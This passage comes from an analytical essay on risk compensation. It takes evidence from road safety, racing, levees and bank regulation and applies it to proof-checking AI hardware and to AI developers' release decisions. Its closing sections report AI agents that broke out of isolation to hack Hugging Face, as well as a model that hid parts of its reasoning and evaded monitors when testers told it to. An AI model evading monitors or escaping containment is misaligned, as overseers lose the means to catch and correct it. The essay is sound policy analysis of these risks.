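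Direct observation of drivers has produced mixed results. After Newfoundland passed a seat-belt law, drivers there showed no sign of going faster or following more closely. But *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, in the safety magazine ISHN, describes a Dutch experiment on real roads in which people who habitually refused to wear belts wore them at the researchers' request. They then drove faster, followed more closely and braked later than they had without belts. They knew they were in an experiment, and these changes might have faded with time. Even so, a mandate forces protection on people who would not have chosen it, and they may react differently from people who adopt it voluntarily.

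### Brakes, airbags and driver assistance

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Tests on closed tracks had shown clear advantages, and an analysis of past crashes in Germany predicted that fitting the brakes to every car would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes a trial in Munich that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, so that careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had different kinds of crashes but about the same number overall, which is consistent with drivers fully offsetting the safety benefit of the brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl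 identified six ways in which drivers compensated. Some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how much the brakes could do in certain conditions, which is false assurance as well as risk compensation.

This is probably the best evidence for a large offset on ordinary roads, though it comes from one city and from taxi drivers, who can pick up another fare if they finish a trip sooner. Poor braking technique might also explain part of a disappointing result. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggests that some drivers may not press the pedal hard enough to benefit.

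The evidence on airbags is harder to interpret because buyers chose their own cars. Reason's *Subtle Impact* (1996) reports research by Peterson, Hoffer and Millner, who found that drivers of cars with airbags had more accidents and caused more of them. They concluded that airbags made people drive more aggressively. Harless and Hoffer (2003), in *Testing for offsetting behavior and adverse recruitment among drivers of airbag-equipped vehicles*, examine whether dangerous drivers were instead more likely to choose these cars.

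Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers, including many who had no accidents. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. In that period, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. The researchers modelled the choice of car and the chance of an accident together, and found that careful drivers were more likely to buy the equipment, whereas the rival explanation requires riskier drivers to be the likelier buyers. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

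The data from Winston and colleagues do not support such a firm conclusion. Their sample contained 646 accidents, but only 16 caused an evident injury or worse. They estimate that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by 20 per cent, with a margin of error that runs from a cut of about 70 per cent to an increase of about 30 per cent. They see considerable offsetting because they compare this estimate with an official prediction of a cut of up to 40 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 40 per cent as the prediction for deaths and 20 per cent for injuries. Most serious accidents cause injuries, not deaths, so the estimate is also consistent with no offset. The researchers did not observe how fast anyone drove.

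Partial automation gives drivers a new reason to relax, since the car may brake or steer for them while they remain responsible for watching the road. Even so, Maheshri and Winston report that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. Their earlier work relied on manufacturers having introduced driver-assistance systems at different times in different versions of otherwise identical cars. Drivers may have become less attentive, but a fall in accidents shows that any loss of attention was too small to cancel the benefit, at least for the systems and years they studied.

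### When winning depends on speed

Car racing avoids many of the complications of studying drivers on ordinary roads. Russell Sobel told the Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that researchers can watch the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars become safer. NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, also requires safety equipment, so drivers cannot choose whether to use it.

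Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR's accident records to measure how drivers respond to safer cars. According to a physicist's summary, Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the study covered 1972 to 1993 and found about 2 per cent more reckless driving for every 10 per cent improvement in safety. The number of injuries did not rise. Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars became safer, so a change in who was racing is unlikely to explain the result.

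Later research by Andrew Maness covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), recklessness rose by as much as 3.8 per cent for each 10 per cent improvement in safety. The offsets below assume that a safer car makes an injury in a crash 10 per cent less likely, and that crashes rise by the same percentage as recklessness. With 2 per cent more crashes, injuries fall by 8.2 per cent instead of 10, an offset of 18 per cent. With 3.8 per cent more, they fall by 6.6 per cent, an offset of 34 per cent.

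Formula One drivers may once have fully offset the benefits of safety changes by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same on average.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied what happened when NASCAR required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but there were more accidents per race. The extra accidents offset only a small part of the drivers' gain in safety, but they increased the danger to spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint did not protect.

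Racing resembles the models of rival developers in that every car receives the same equipment, so nobody gains an advantage from the equipment itself, yet each driver can now risk passes that used to be too dangerous. The evidence is limited because researchers infer recklessness mostly from accidents, which may also rise because cars get faster or the rules change. People who race for a living are also unusually willing to take risks.

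### Do people hold risk constant?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed an extreme form of risk compensation called *risk homeostasis*. He argued that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior to keep to it, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. A driver who feels safer than the target speeds up, and one who feels less safe slows down. If so, unless a safety device changes people's target, they eventually offset its whole benefit and it has no lasting effect on accidents. In Trammell's model, a developer behaves this way if it regards life without risky AI as no better than a catastrophe.

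The Munich trial was designed to test this theory, and its result fits. Building Speed describes an episode from Sweden that also fits. In 1967 the country switched from driving on the left to the right, which must have felt dangerous. Insurance claims fell by 40 per cent for six weeks, then returned to normal, and within two years deaths were back at their earlier level. But this shows only that people respond to danger they can feel, which they could do without having a fixed target.

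The other evidence is hard to reconcile with a constant level of risk. Seat-belt laws reduced deaths in cars, and the reduction seemed to last. NASCAR drivers had strong reasons to offset their extra safety by driving more dangerously, but apparently offset only a fraction of it. Maheshri and Winston note that the rate of road deaths in the United States fell by an average of 3 per cent a year from 1920 to 2010. A defender of Wilde could answer that people's target levels of risk fell as they became richer, or that they kept their total risk the same by driving further. But if the target can change whenever deaths fall, no evidence could count against the theory.

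People would also have to perceive risk very accurately. Hardly anyone could sense that their annual chance of dying on the road had fallen from, say, 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 8,000, so few could respond precisely to the change. O'Neill and Williams, cited by Winston and colleagues, went further and claimed in 1998 that studies had repeatedly refuted the whole idea of offsetting behaviour. The racing results make that hard to accept. People do seem to compensate in some circumstances, and a regulator needs to know what those circumstances are.

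### Which of these cases resembles an AI developer

James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention in 2000, gave four conditions that make compensation more likely. People have to be able to notice the safety measure, and it has to affect them. They also need a motive to change their behaviour and the freedom to do so. The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

| Safety measure | Noticeable? | Affects the user? | Motive to take more risk | Freedom to do so | Offset |
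|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car features of the 1960s | Some of them | Yes | Moderate | Moderate | Full according to Peltzman, little or none according to Garbacz |
| Seat belts | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Moderate | None or partial |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Yes | Yes | Strong | Moderate | Apparently full |
| Racing safety equipment | Yes | Yes | Strong | High | Partial in NASCAR, apparently full in early Formula One |
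| Proof-checking chips | Yes | Yes | Strong | Depends on the mandate | Unknown |

The conditions give another reason to doubt Peltzman's estimate. A driver can feel a seat belt but cannot notice that the steering column would collapse safely in a crash, so it is odd that such features would have produced a full offset. The conditions also distinguish between cyclists who wear helmets. As an example of what the theory predicts, Winston and colleagues mention cyclists who ride dangerous off-road trails because they are wearing a helmet. A commuter in slow city traffic notices a helmet just as much but has fewer chances to ride differently because of it.

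A developer would certainly notice a proof-checking chip, because the developer could not run a program without a proof and would probably advertise the proof. The chip would affect the developer by making a costly accident less likely. Profit and competition give developers a strong motive to use the extra safety. On the first three conditions, a developer looks much more like a racing driver or a Munich taxi driver than like a commuter wearing a seat belt.

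Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the law. If the mandate caps the size of training runs and the number of copies in use, the developer is like a driver in heavy traffic, who may feel very safe but cannot go any faster. If it licenses any program with a valid proof, the developer is closer to a racing driver on an open track. The road evidence therefore supports the same distinction between caps and licences as the models, without relying on their assumptions about how benefits grow.

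Applying NASCAR's offset of 18 to 34 per cent to AI would be a mistake, because racing offsets leave out most of the possible growth in exposure and so may be too low. A racing driver can take more risk within a race but can drive only one car at a time, and the calendar fixes the number of races. A licensed developer could run 100 times as many copies of a program if it could pay for the chips. Maheshri and Winston point out a similar freedom in fully self-driving cars, whose passengers still decide where and when to travel.

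### Where the comparison breaks down

Drivers bear much of the risk they create. Someone who speeds because their car has an airbag may still die in a crash, and fear of dying probably restrains even racing drivers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, would be people who had no part in building or running the system. The outcomes for pedestrians, spectators and pit crews are therefore more relevant to AI than those for drivers. They are also less reassuring, although the best studies of seat belts found no clear harm to people outside cars.

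Drivers also get frequent reminders of what can go wrong. When Cohen and Einav wrote, crashes killed more than 100 Americans a day, and most drivers had probably seen an accident or had a near miss. Someone who expects too much of anti-lock brakes may discover the mistake on the first icy morning, usually with nothing worse than a fright or a dented bumper. Such experience can correct false assurance before it does much damage. A flaw in a proof checker or a world model might give no warning until it caused a disaster, and until then each year without an incident would seem to confirm that the chip was working.

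Success can make this problem worse. No driver died in NASCAR's top three series between 2001 and 2015. In 2015, Building Speed counted eight full-time drivers in the leading series, in a field of more than 40, who had already been racing at the time of the last deaths. If proof-checking chips prevented small accidents for many years, AI companies would likewise fill up with people who had never seen a serious accident, and those people would decide how far to trust the next proof.

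## Evidence from flood defences and bank regulation

Flood defences and bank rules may be a better guide than road safety to how a state or an AI company would use proof-checking hardware, for two reasons. Governments and firms often respond to protection by building things they cannot easily undo, such as a suburb on a floodplain, whereas a driver who has trusted new brakes too much can slow down the next day. Much of the risk that governments and firms take also falls on other people.

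### How a levee can increase flood losses

A levee is a bank of earth or concrete that keeps a river off the land beside it. Engineers build it to hold back floods up to a certain height, such as the level the river reaches on average once in a hundred years. The land behind the levee stays dry in smaller floods, so people who would once have avoided that land build houses there. When the river eventually rises above the levee or breaks through it, the water reaches far more property than it would have before the levee was built. After decades without a flood, many residents may also be unprepared for one.

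Suppose 1,000 houses stand beside a river. On average, a small flood causes $2 million of damage once every 10 years, and a large flood causes $100 million once every 200 years. The average loss is therefore $0.7 million a year, with $0.2 million from small floods and $0.5 million from large ones. A levee that stops only the small floods cuts the average loss to $0.5 million a year. If people then build 400 more houses of the same kind, the average loss returns to $0.7 million a year, and a large flood now causes $140 million of damage.

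The levee removes less than a third of the average loss, so growth of only 40 per cent cancels the gain. Proof-checking hardware could have the same weakness if it prevents the common accidents that a specification describes but not the rare ones that nobody thought of.

The American geographer Gilbert White described this pattern in 1945, and it later became known as the *levee effect*. After New Orleans flooded, *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) described a broader "safe development paradox", in which the federal government had greatly increased the potential for catastrophic losses in hazardous areas by trying to make them safer. The paper also described a "local government paradox", in which local officials pay too little attention to making their citizens less vulnerable, even though disasters harm those citizens most.

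### How much building levees attract

In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) compared housing development in areas of the United States with and without new levees. They found that a new levee increased the rate of residential building by more than 50 per cent. The effect lasted for decades but weakened with time.

A 50 per cent higher rate of building can lead to a much smaller percentage increase in the number of houses. If the 1,000 houses in the example increase by 1.5 per cent a year with the levee and 1 per cent without it, the levee leads to about 10 per cent more houses after 20 years. These extra houses cancel about a quarter of the levee's expected benefit. Georgic and Klaiber also warn of a partial offset.

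In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues combined records of thousands of levee systems across the United States with about 70 years of land-use data. They compared urban growth before and after each levee's construction, both on the protected land and in the surrounding county. Growth accelerated more on the protected land, but this effect appears to have reversed over time. The researchers think that laws on floodplain development may be the reason. If they are right, a government can keep its levees and still limit how much is built behind them.

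Bangladesh offers a comparison between neighbouring places with different levels of protection. Since the 1960s a levee has run along the west bank of the Jamuna River but not the east bank, and engineers strengthened it in the 1990s at the town of Sirajganj. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, compared two rural areas and two towns. The densities and numbers of deaths below follow from their figures for area, population and death rates:

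| Area | Protection | People per square kilometre, 2011 | Deaths per 100,000 in the 2017 flood | Approximate number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Jamalpur | None | 840 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Rural Gaibandha | Levee | 1,500 | 3 | 3 |
| Gaibandha town | Weaker levee | 4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Sirajganj town | Stronger levee | 8,400 | 2 | 3 |

The findings on population are fairly convincing. The two towns grew at similar rates before the levee, and Sirajganj grew much faster afterwards. In another pair of districts, the protected one gained 22 people per square kilometre each year, compared with 10 in the unprotected one. The difference in death rates is much weaker evidence, because one or two more deaths in an unprotected area could have eliminated it. Ferdous and colleagues urge caution about their results, partly because the areas also differ in literacy. They add that the protected places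 suffer less damage from ordinary floods.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the newest global estimate in *Mapping global floodplain development disparities highlights drivers underlying intensifying flood losses*. Between 2000 and 2020, economic output per square kilometre of floodplain grew 4.51 times as fast in regions protected against a 100-year flood or worse as in regions without protection against even a 10-year flood. They attribute this to the levee effect, but the cause could also run the other way, since a booming region can afford better levees and has more to protect. They also found that floodplain populations grew faster in poorer countries than in rich ones, so people also move to floodplains for reasons besides flood protection.

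### Where the levee effect is weak or absent

Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the safe development paradox. They found conclusive evidence of the effect in 69.6 per cent of the studies, while 5.4 per cent (three studies) showed that it was absent or counteracted. Researchers probably choose places where they already suspect the effect, which would inflate the first figure. Fusinato and colleagues also report that 42.9 per cent of the studies looked only at exposure. They argue that more people or buildings behind a levee cannot by themselves establish the paradox, because the residents may still be well prepared.

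One exception is Brisbane, Australia, where Starominski-Uehara (2021) found that people living below a dam, who had been through earlier disasters, did not feel safe and continued to take precautions.

Recent building in the United States also suggests that developers do not always favour dangerous land. Grist, an environmental news outlet, reports that they have built 844,000 homes on floodplains since the turn of the century, fewer than if they had chosen available plots at random. This result covers floodplains both with and without levees, but it fits the evidence that regulation can restrain building.

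A levee can still be useful despite the extra exposure. A study of the Mississippi River system, described in UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, found that levees increased the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them. In the district studied, they also prevented $51 million of damage a year. A proof-checking mandate could likewise reduce total harm while putting some people in more danger, and a regulator who looked only at the total would overlook this.

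Flood maps can also affect where people build. *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM) in the United States, describes research on official flood maps in more than 2,300 counties. The research found that up to 24 per cent of all development in the country lies within 250 metres of a mapped flood zone. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the country's suitable land lies in the same strip. Still, a flood map divides land into risky and safe even though the danger changes gradually, and a chip that reports only pass or fail would divide AI systems in the same way. Developers would then have good reason to build systems that only just pass.

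### Banks that estimated their own risk

The closest parallel to a developer writing its own safety case comes from banking. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with *capital*, money from its owners that absorbs losses when borrowers cannot repay. Under the standard approach, a German bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, however likely the company was to default. This encouraged banks to choose riskier borrowers, who pay higher interest.

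In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II also let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then converted the estimate into a capital requirement. At an estimate of 0.38 per cent, a typical figure, the requirement was €5.19 per €100. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it in this way.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses loan records from Germany's central bank to test whether the estimates were accurate. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 large ones chose the new approach. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models, which could take up to five years. During that period, a lower estimate reduced the capital a bank needed for the "treated" loans it had already moved, but not for the "untreated" loans still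 waiting to move.

Some companies had a treated loan from one bank and an untreated loan from another. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the same company would default within the next year, so honest differences in method should not have depended on which loan was treated. But for the same company in the same year, the estimates for treated loans were 22 to 29 per cent lower. Correcting them would have raised the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

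Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with what happened. These are averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

| | Untreated loans | Treated loans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default that the bank reported | 2.6 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.2 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Interest rate | 7.9 per cent | 8.8 per cent |

The financial crisis cannot easily explain the gap. A recession should have made the estimates for both kinds of loan too low, but those for untreated loans were slightly too high on average. The estimates for treated loans also remained too low after the economy recovered. The models for treated loans underestimated the overall chance of default, but they were better at identifying which companies would default, so they were not worse in general.

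The underestimates were largest where they saved the most capital. In the quarter of treated loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent of the loans defaulted. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower risks than better-funded banks for the same company. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their treated loans, 76 per cent more than they had to hold.

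Banks that adopted the new approach responded to the lower requirements by increasing their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that did not. Large banks may have differed from small ones in other ways, but within the adopting banks, loans under the new approach also grew by about 8 per cent more than other loans. Lending increased most to borrowers who appeared safe, as the reform intended, but the banks underestimated the risk of these borrowers most.

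This is good evidence that the rules left banks with less protection than regulators intended. It does not show that more banks failed as a result, and Behn and colleagues do not try to weigh the danger against the benefits of extra lending.

### When a developer supplies its own world model

A developer that supplies the world model for its own proof, like a bank under Basel II, provides the description of risk that determines what it may do. Suppose the seller of the chlorine program wants it to target 3.8 milligrams per litre, close to the legal limit of 4, because more chlorine kills more bacteria. The world model assumes that the sensors are never wrong by more than 0.1 milligrams per litre, so the chip accepts a proof that the level stays below 3.9. If the sensors can really be wrong by 0.3, the level can reach 4.1. The proof is still valid, and the chip cannot detect the problem.

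The seller need not have lied. Behn and colleagues found no evidence of outright fraud by the banks, and the risk estimates for existing loans did not fall when those loans moved to the new approach. The underestimates came mainly from new loans, possibly because bankers left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. Similarly, a developer could omit a rare type of sensor fault because nobody had measured it properly.

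Selection can also produce bias when nobody intends to mislead. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms and win the business, so each bank tends to end up with loans whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but they think the higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew treated loans were riskier. An AI developer might try hundreds of world models until one allowed a proof to succeed. A regulator who saw only that model would not know how many models with more cautious assumptions had failed.

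Ammann's remedy for uncertainty is a world model that allows for more than could really happen. Each added possibility makes the proof harder and may force the program to behave more cautiously. Developers are best placed to widen the model, but they therefore have a financial reason to keep it narrow.

Having the regulator write the world model might reduce the bias, but Behn and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people have an incentive to score well on it. Developers could still search for programs that were safe according to the model but dangerous in ways that it left out.

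The comparison partly favours proof-checking hardware, because narrow physical world models may be easier to police than bank models. Outsiders can test a claim about a sensor in a laboratory, whereas nobody can learn a company's true chance of default from a single inspection. That advantage largely disappears outside such narrow fields.

### What deposit insurance does to banks

Deposit insurance is a promise, usually from a government, to repay a bank's customers if the bank fails. Without it, a rumour can start a run in which everyone withdraws their money at once, and even a sound bank may collapse. But deposit insurance is also a standard case of moral hazard. Insured customers have little reason to check whether their bank is reckless, so the bank can take more risk without losing their deposits.

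Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, studied 4,109 publicly traded banks in 96 countries. From 2004 to 2006, banks were riskier and financial systems more fragile in countries with more generous deposit insurance. During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks in those countries had lower risk. Anginer and colleagues found that, over the whole period, the harm in normal times outweighed the benefit in the crisis. Good bank supervision reduced the harm in normal times.

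*Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache, 2000), an older study of 61 countries from 1980 to 1997, found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking less stable, especially in countries with weak institutions. The effect was also stronger where the insurance covered more of people's deposits and where the government ran it. Countries differ in many other ways, and some may have introduced deposit insurance because their banks were already in trouble, so neither study settles how much harm the insurance itself caused. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt nevertheless conclude that a country should assess and repair its supervision before adopting explicit deposit insurance.

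A proof-checking chip could weaken scrutiny in a similar way, even though it compensates no one. An insurer or a hospital that buys an AI system may currently ask difficult questions about it. If the buyer accepts the chip's certificate instead, the developer has one less reason to be careful. The banking studies suggest that this would matter most in countries where the regulator is too weak to ask those questions itself. A mandate that worked well in a country with expert regulators could therefore do harm if countries with weaker regulators copied it.

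### How proof-checking hardware compares

The table compares the cases on four points. The entries for proof-checking hardware are judgements.

| | Levees | Banks' own risk models | Deposit insurance | Proof-checking hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from extra exposure? | Builders, landowners and local government | Bank owners and borrowers | Bank owners and borrowers | Developers, customers and the governments that host them |
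| Who bears the loss? | Residents and taxpayers | Bank owners first, then creditors and taxpayers | The insurance fund and possibly taxpayers | Potentially anyone, including people abroad |
| How rare is failure? | Often decades apart | Defaults are common, banking crises rare | Banking crises are rare | Unknown, and possibly without precedent |
| Can the regulator see the underlying risk? | Largely | Partly, after years of data | Partly, if supervision is good | Computing use, yes; gaps in the world model, often not |

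Governments can also gain from extra exposure. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk And Long Term Damage* (2016), the scientist Pinter criticises the levees around Natomas, a district of Sacramento, California, because their purpose was to encourage billions of dollars of construction. Builders profited and the local tax base grew, while residents and state and national taxpayers took on the long-term risk. A government with a large AI industry would have similar reasons to approve generous specifications, since it would collect the taxes and might gain an advantage over its rivals.

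Pinter does support levees that protect existing valuable districts, such as downtown Sacramento. Similarly, a mandate that adds protection to AI systems already in use is more likely to reduce total harm than one that a government introduces to permit systems it would otherwise forbid.

People who bear the losses have less chance to protect themselves from an AI catastrophe than from a flood or bank failure. Someone thinking of buying a house behind a levee can see the river and choose to live elsewhere, and insured depositors get their money back up to a limit. Victims of an AI catastrophe might have no such choice and receive no compensation. Firms can also pay out their profits before the losses arrive. In the German study, banks using their own models paid out 40 per cent of their profits to shareholders, while the others as a group kept all their profits and raised more capital.

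Wrong risk estimates are harder to detect when failures are rare. Bank supervisors could check estimates against frequent defaults, about one loan in forty each year, and still failed to stop the underestimates. Suppose that a world model puts the chance of a poisoning at 1 in 10,000 per treatment plant per year, but the true chance is 1 in 1,000. If 100 plants use the program for ten years, there is still a 37 per cent chance that no poisoning occurs, and ten years without one would do little to reveal that the estimate was ten times too low. If a failure could happen only once, past experience would not help to check the estimate.

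The underlying risk is also harder to see when there is more to check. Many of the German banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total, and supervisors examined the models one at a time. The supervisors did not see the interest rates on individual loans, which predicted defaults better than the official estimates did. An AI regulator could face a similar backlog if every program came with its own world model.

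Proof-checking hardware could make exposure much easier to see. If the chips counted computation and running copies, a regulator could see within days that developers were expanding, whereas researchers needed decades of land-use records to measure the growth of towns behind levees. But the regulator could not tell from the count whether the world model was sound.

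## What AI developers have done when safeguards changed

Evidence about drivers, builders and bankers applies to AI companies only by analogy, but AI companies have also made release decisions that depended on a safeguard. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a more capable model after strengthening its protections. Each also held work back when it judged its protections too weak. Although none of these decisions involved proof-checking hardware, they are the most direct evidence of how a developer might treat it.

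### Safeguards as permission to release

Both companies have a safety framework, a written policy that links a model's capabilities to the protections it must have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

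OpenAI promises not to deploy a model it rates High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model.

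Safeguards are therefore meant to allow more deployment, and a release that follows one is not in itself a sign of recklessness. The release is justified if the safeguard removes enough harm. The framework allows OpenAI to deploy models at any level of capability on that condition.

OpenAI also gives itself this permission, whereas the German banks that estimated their own risks needed a supervisor to approve their models. An internal group at OpenAI recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

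Competition can also lead developers to lower their standards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A mandate that bound every developer would remove this reason for lowering standards, but a national mandate would not if foreign rivals were exempt.

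### Anthropic's stronger protections in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has not yet established that the model is well below it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company did not yet know whether the model needed them.

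The new protections included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so copying something as large as a model would take a long time and the thief might be noticed.

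Anthropic disclosed the limits of these safeguards. The classifiers do not address other kinds of misuse, and the company expected people to discover new *jailbreaks*, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The security controls mainly target criminals and other attackers without state backing. A customer who heard only that a model had "Level 3" protection could easily overestimate that protection, just as a minister could overestimate what a passed proof shows.

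It is unclear whether these protections led to a release that would not otherwise have happened. If Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, Anthropic could have released it under the old protections, and the new ones made people safer without exposing them to more risk. If it was above the threshold, the policy would have blocked its release without the new protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites a report in TIME that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. This finding supports the second possibility but does not settle the question.

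According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company prepared the protections because it expected its next models to be more likely to need them. It then released the stronger protections and the more capable model to customers at the same time, without the long lag that Trammell hoped for before anyone could take advantage of a safety improvement.

### OpenAI's release of Astra

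In summer 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined for the evaluation group METR how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident in which trust in containment proved misplaced. OpenAI was also preparing a new model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack. Its decisions over the next few weeks are the most detailed public record of a developer adjusting to doubts about its safeguards:

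| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on it that fell short of stricter controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new security requirements |
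| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 29 September | Added always-on agents powered by Astra to the published account of the model's safety |

The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to reduce exposure when it lost confidence in its protections. This is the reverse of risk compensation, but it suggests that at least one leading developer does hold back, and a new safeguard can lead a developer to relax only if it was holding back before. However, OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after it first announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

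The cause of the slowdown is hard to identify because two things had changed at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

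OpenAI was also defining stricter security requirements while it had a valuable model that still had to meet them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework itself because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The new rules may well be better than the old ones, which OpenAI wrote before it had a model like Astra to study. But a developer that writes requirements when it already has the model has an obvious interest in requirements the model can meet. A regulator would face similar pressure if it wrote specifications for proof-checking chips after companies had built the systems they wanted to run.

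Some evidence suggests that the safeguards had improved enough to matter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

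By the break-even test, nearly five times as many harmful requests would cancel the gain if the jailbreak figures held in real use. For misbehaviour by the model itself, twice as many tasks would cancel it. These multiples may be too low, because the tests leave out some of Astra's other protections. They are also valid only if each failure does the same amount of damage, which is doubtful because OpenAI rates the new model as far better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

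One safeguard, the monitoring of Astra's written reasoning for signs of trouble, became weaker. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning revealed, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, on the grounds that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions overall. That may be sensible, but it relies less on a safeguard that people can inspect and more on the model's own good behaviour. If the tests of that behaviour are wrong, the monitors are now less likely to catch the mistake.

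OpenAI did limit exposure in one respect, by planning to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and then to more people who defend computer systems. But general use soon widened. Less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) added a section on always-on agents called dots to Astra's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. A regulator who assessed Astra only on its release date would have missed this new use of the model.

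Monitoring also restrains use slightly because it costs money every time the model runs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, although the figure varies widely. With proof-checking hardware, most of the expense would come at the start, when someone has to find the proof. Checking that proof on another thousand chips would cost little, so the safeguard would hardly discourage a developer from running more copies.

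### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

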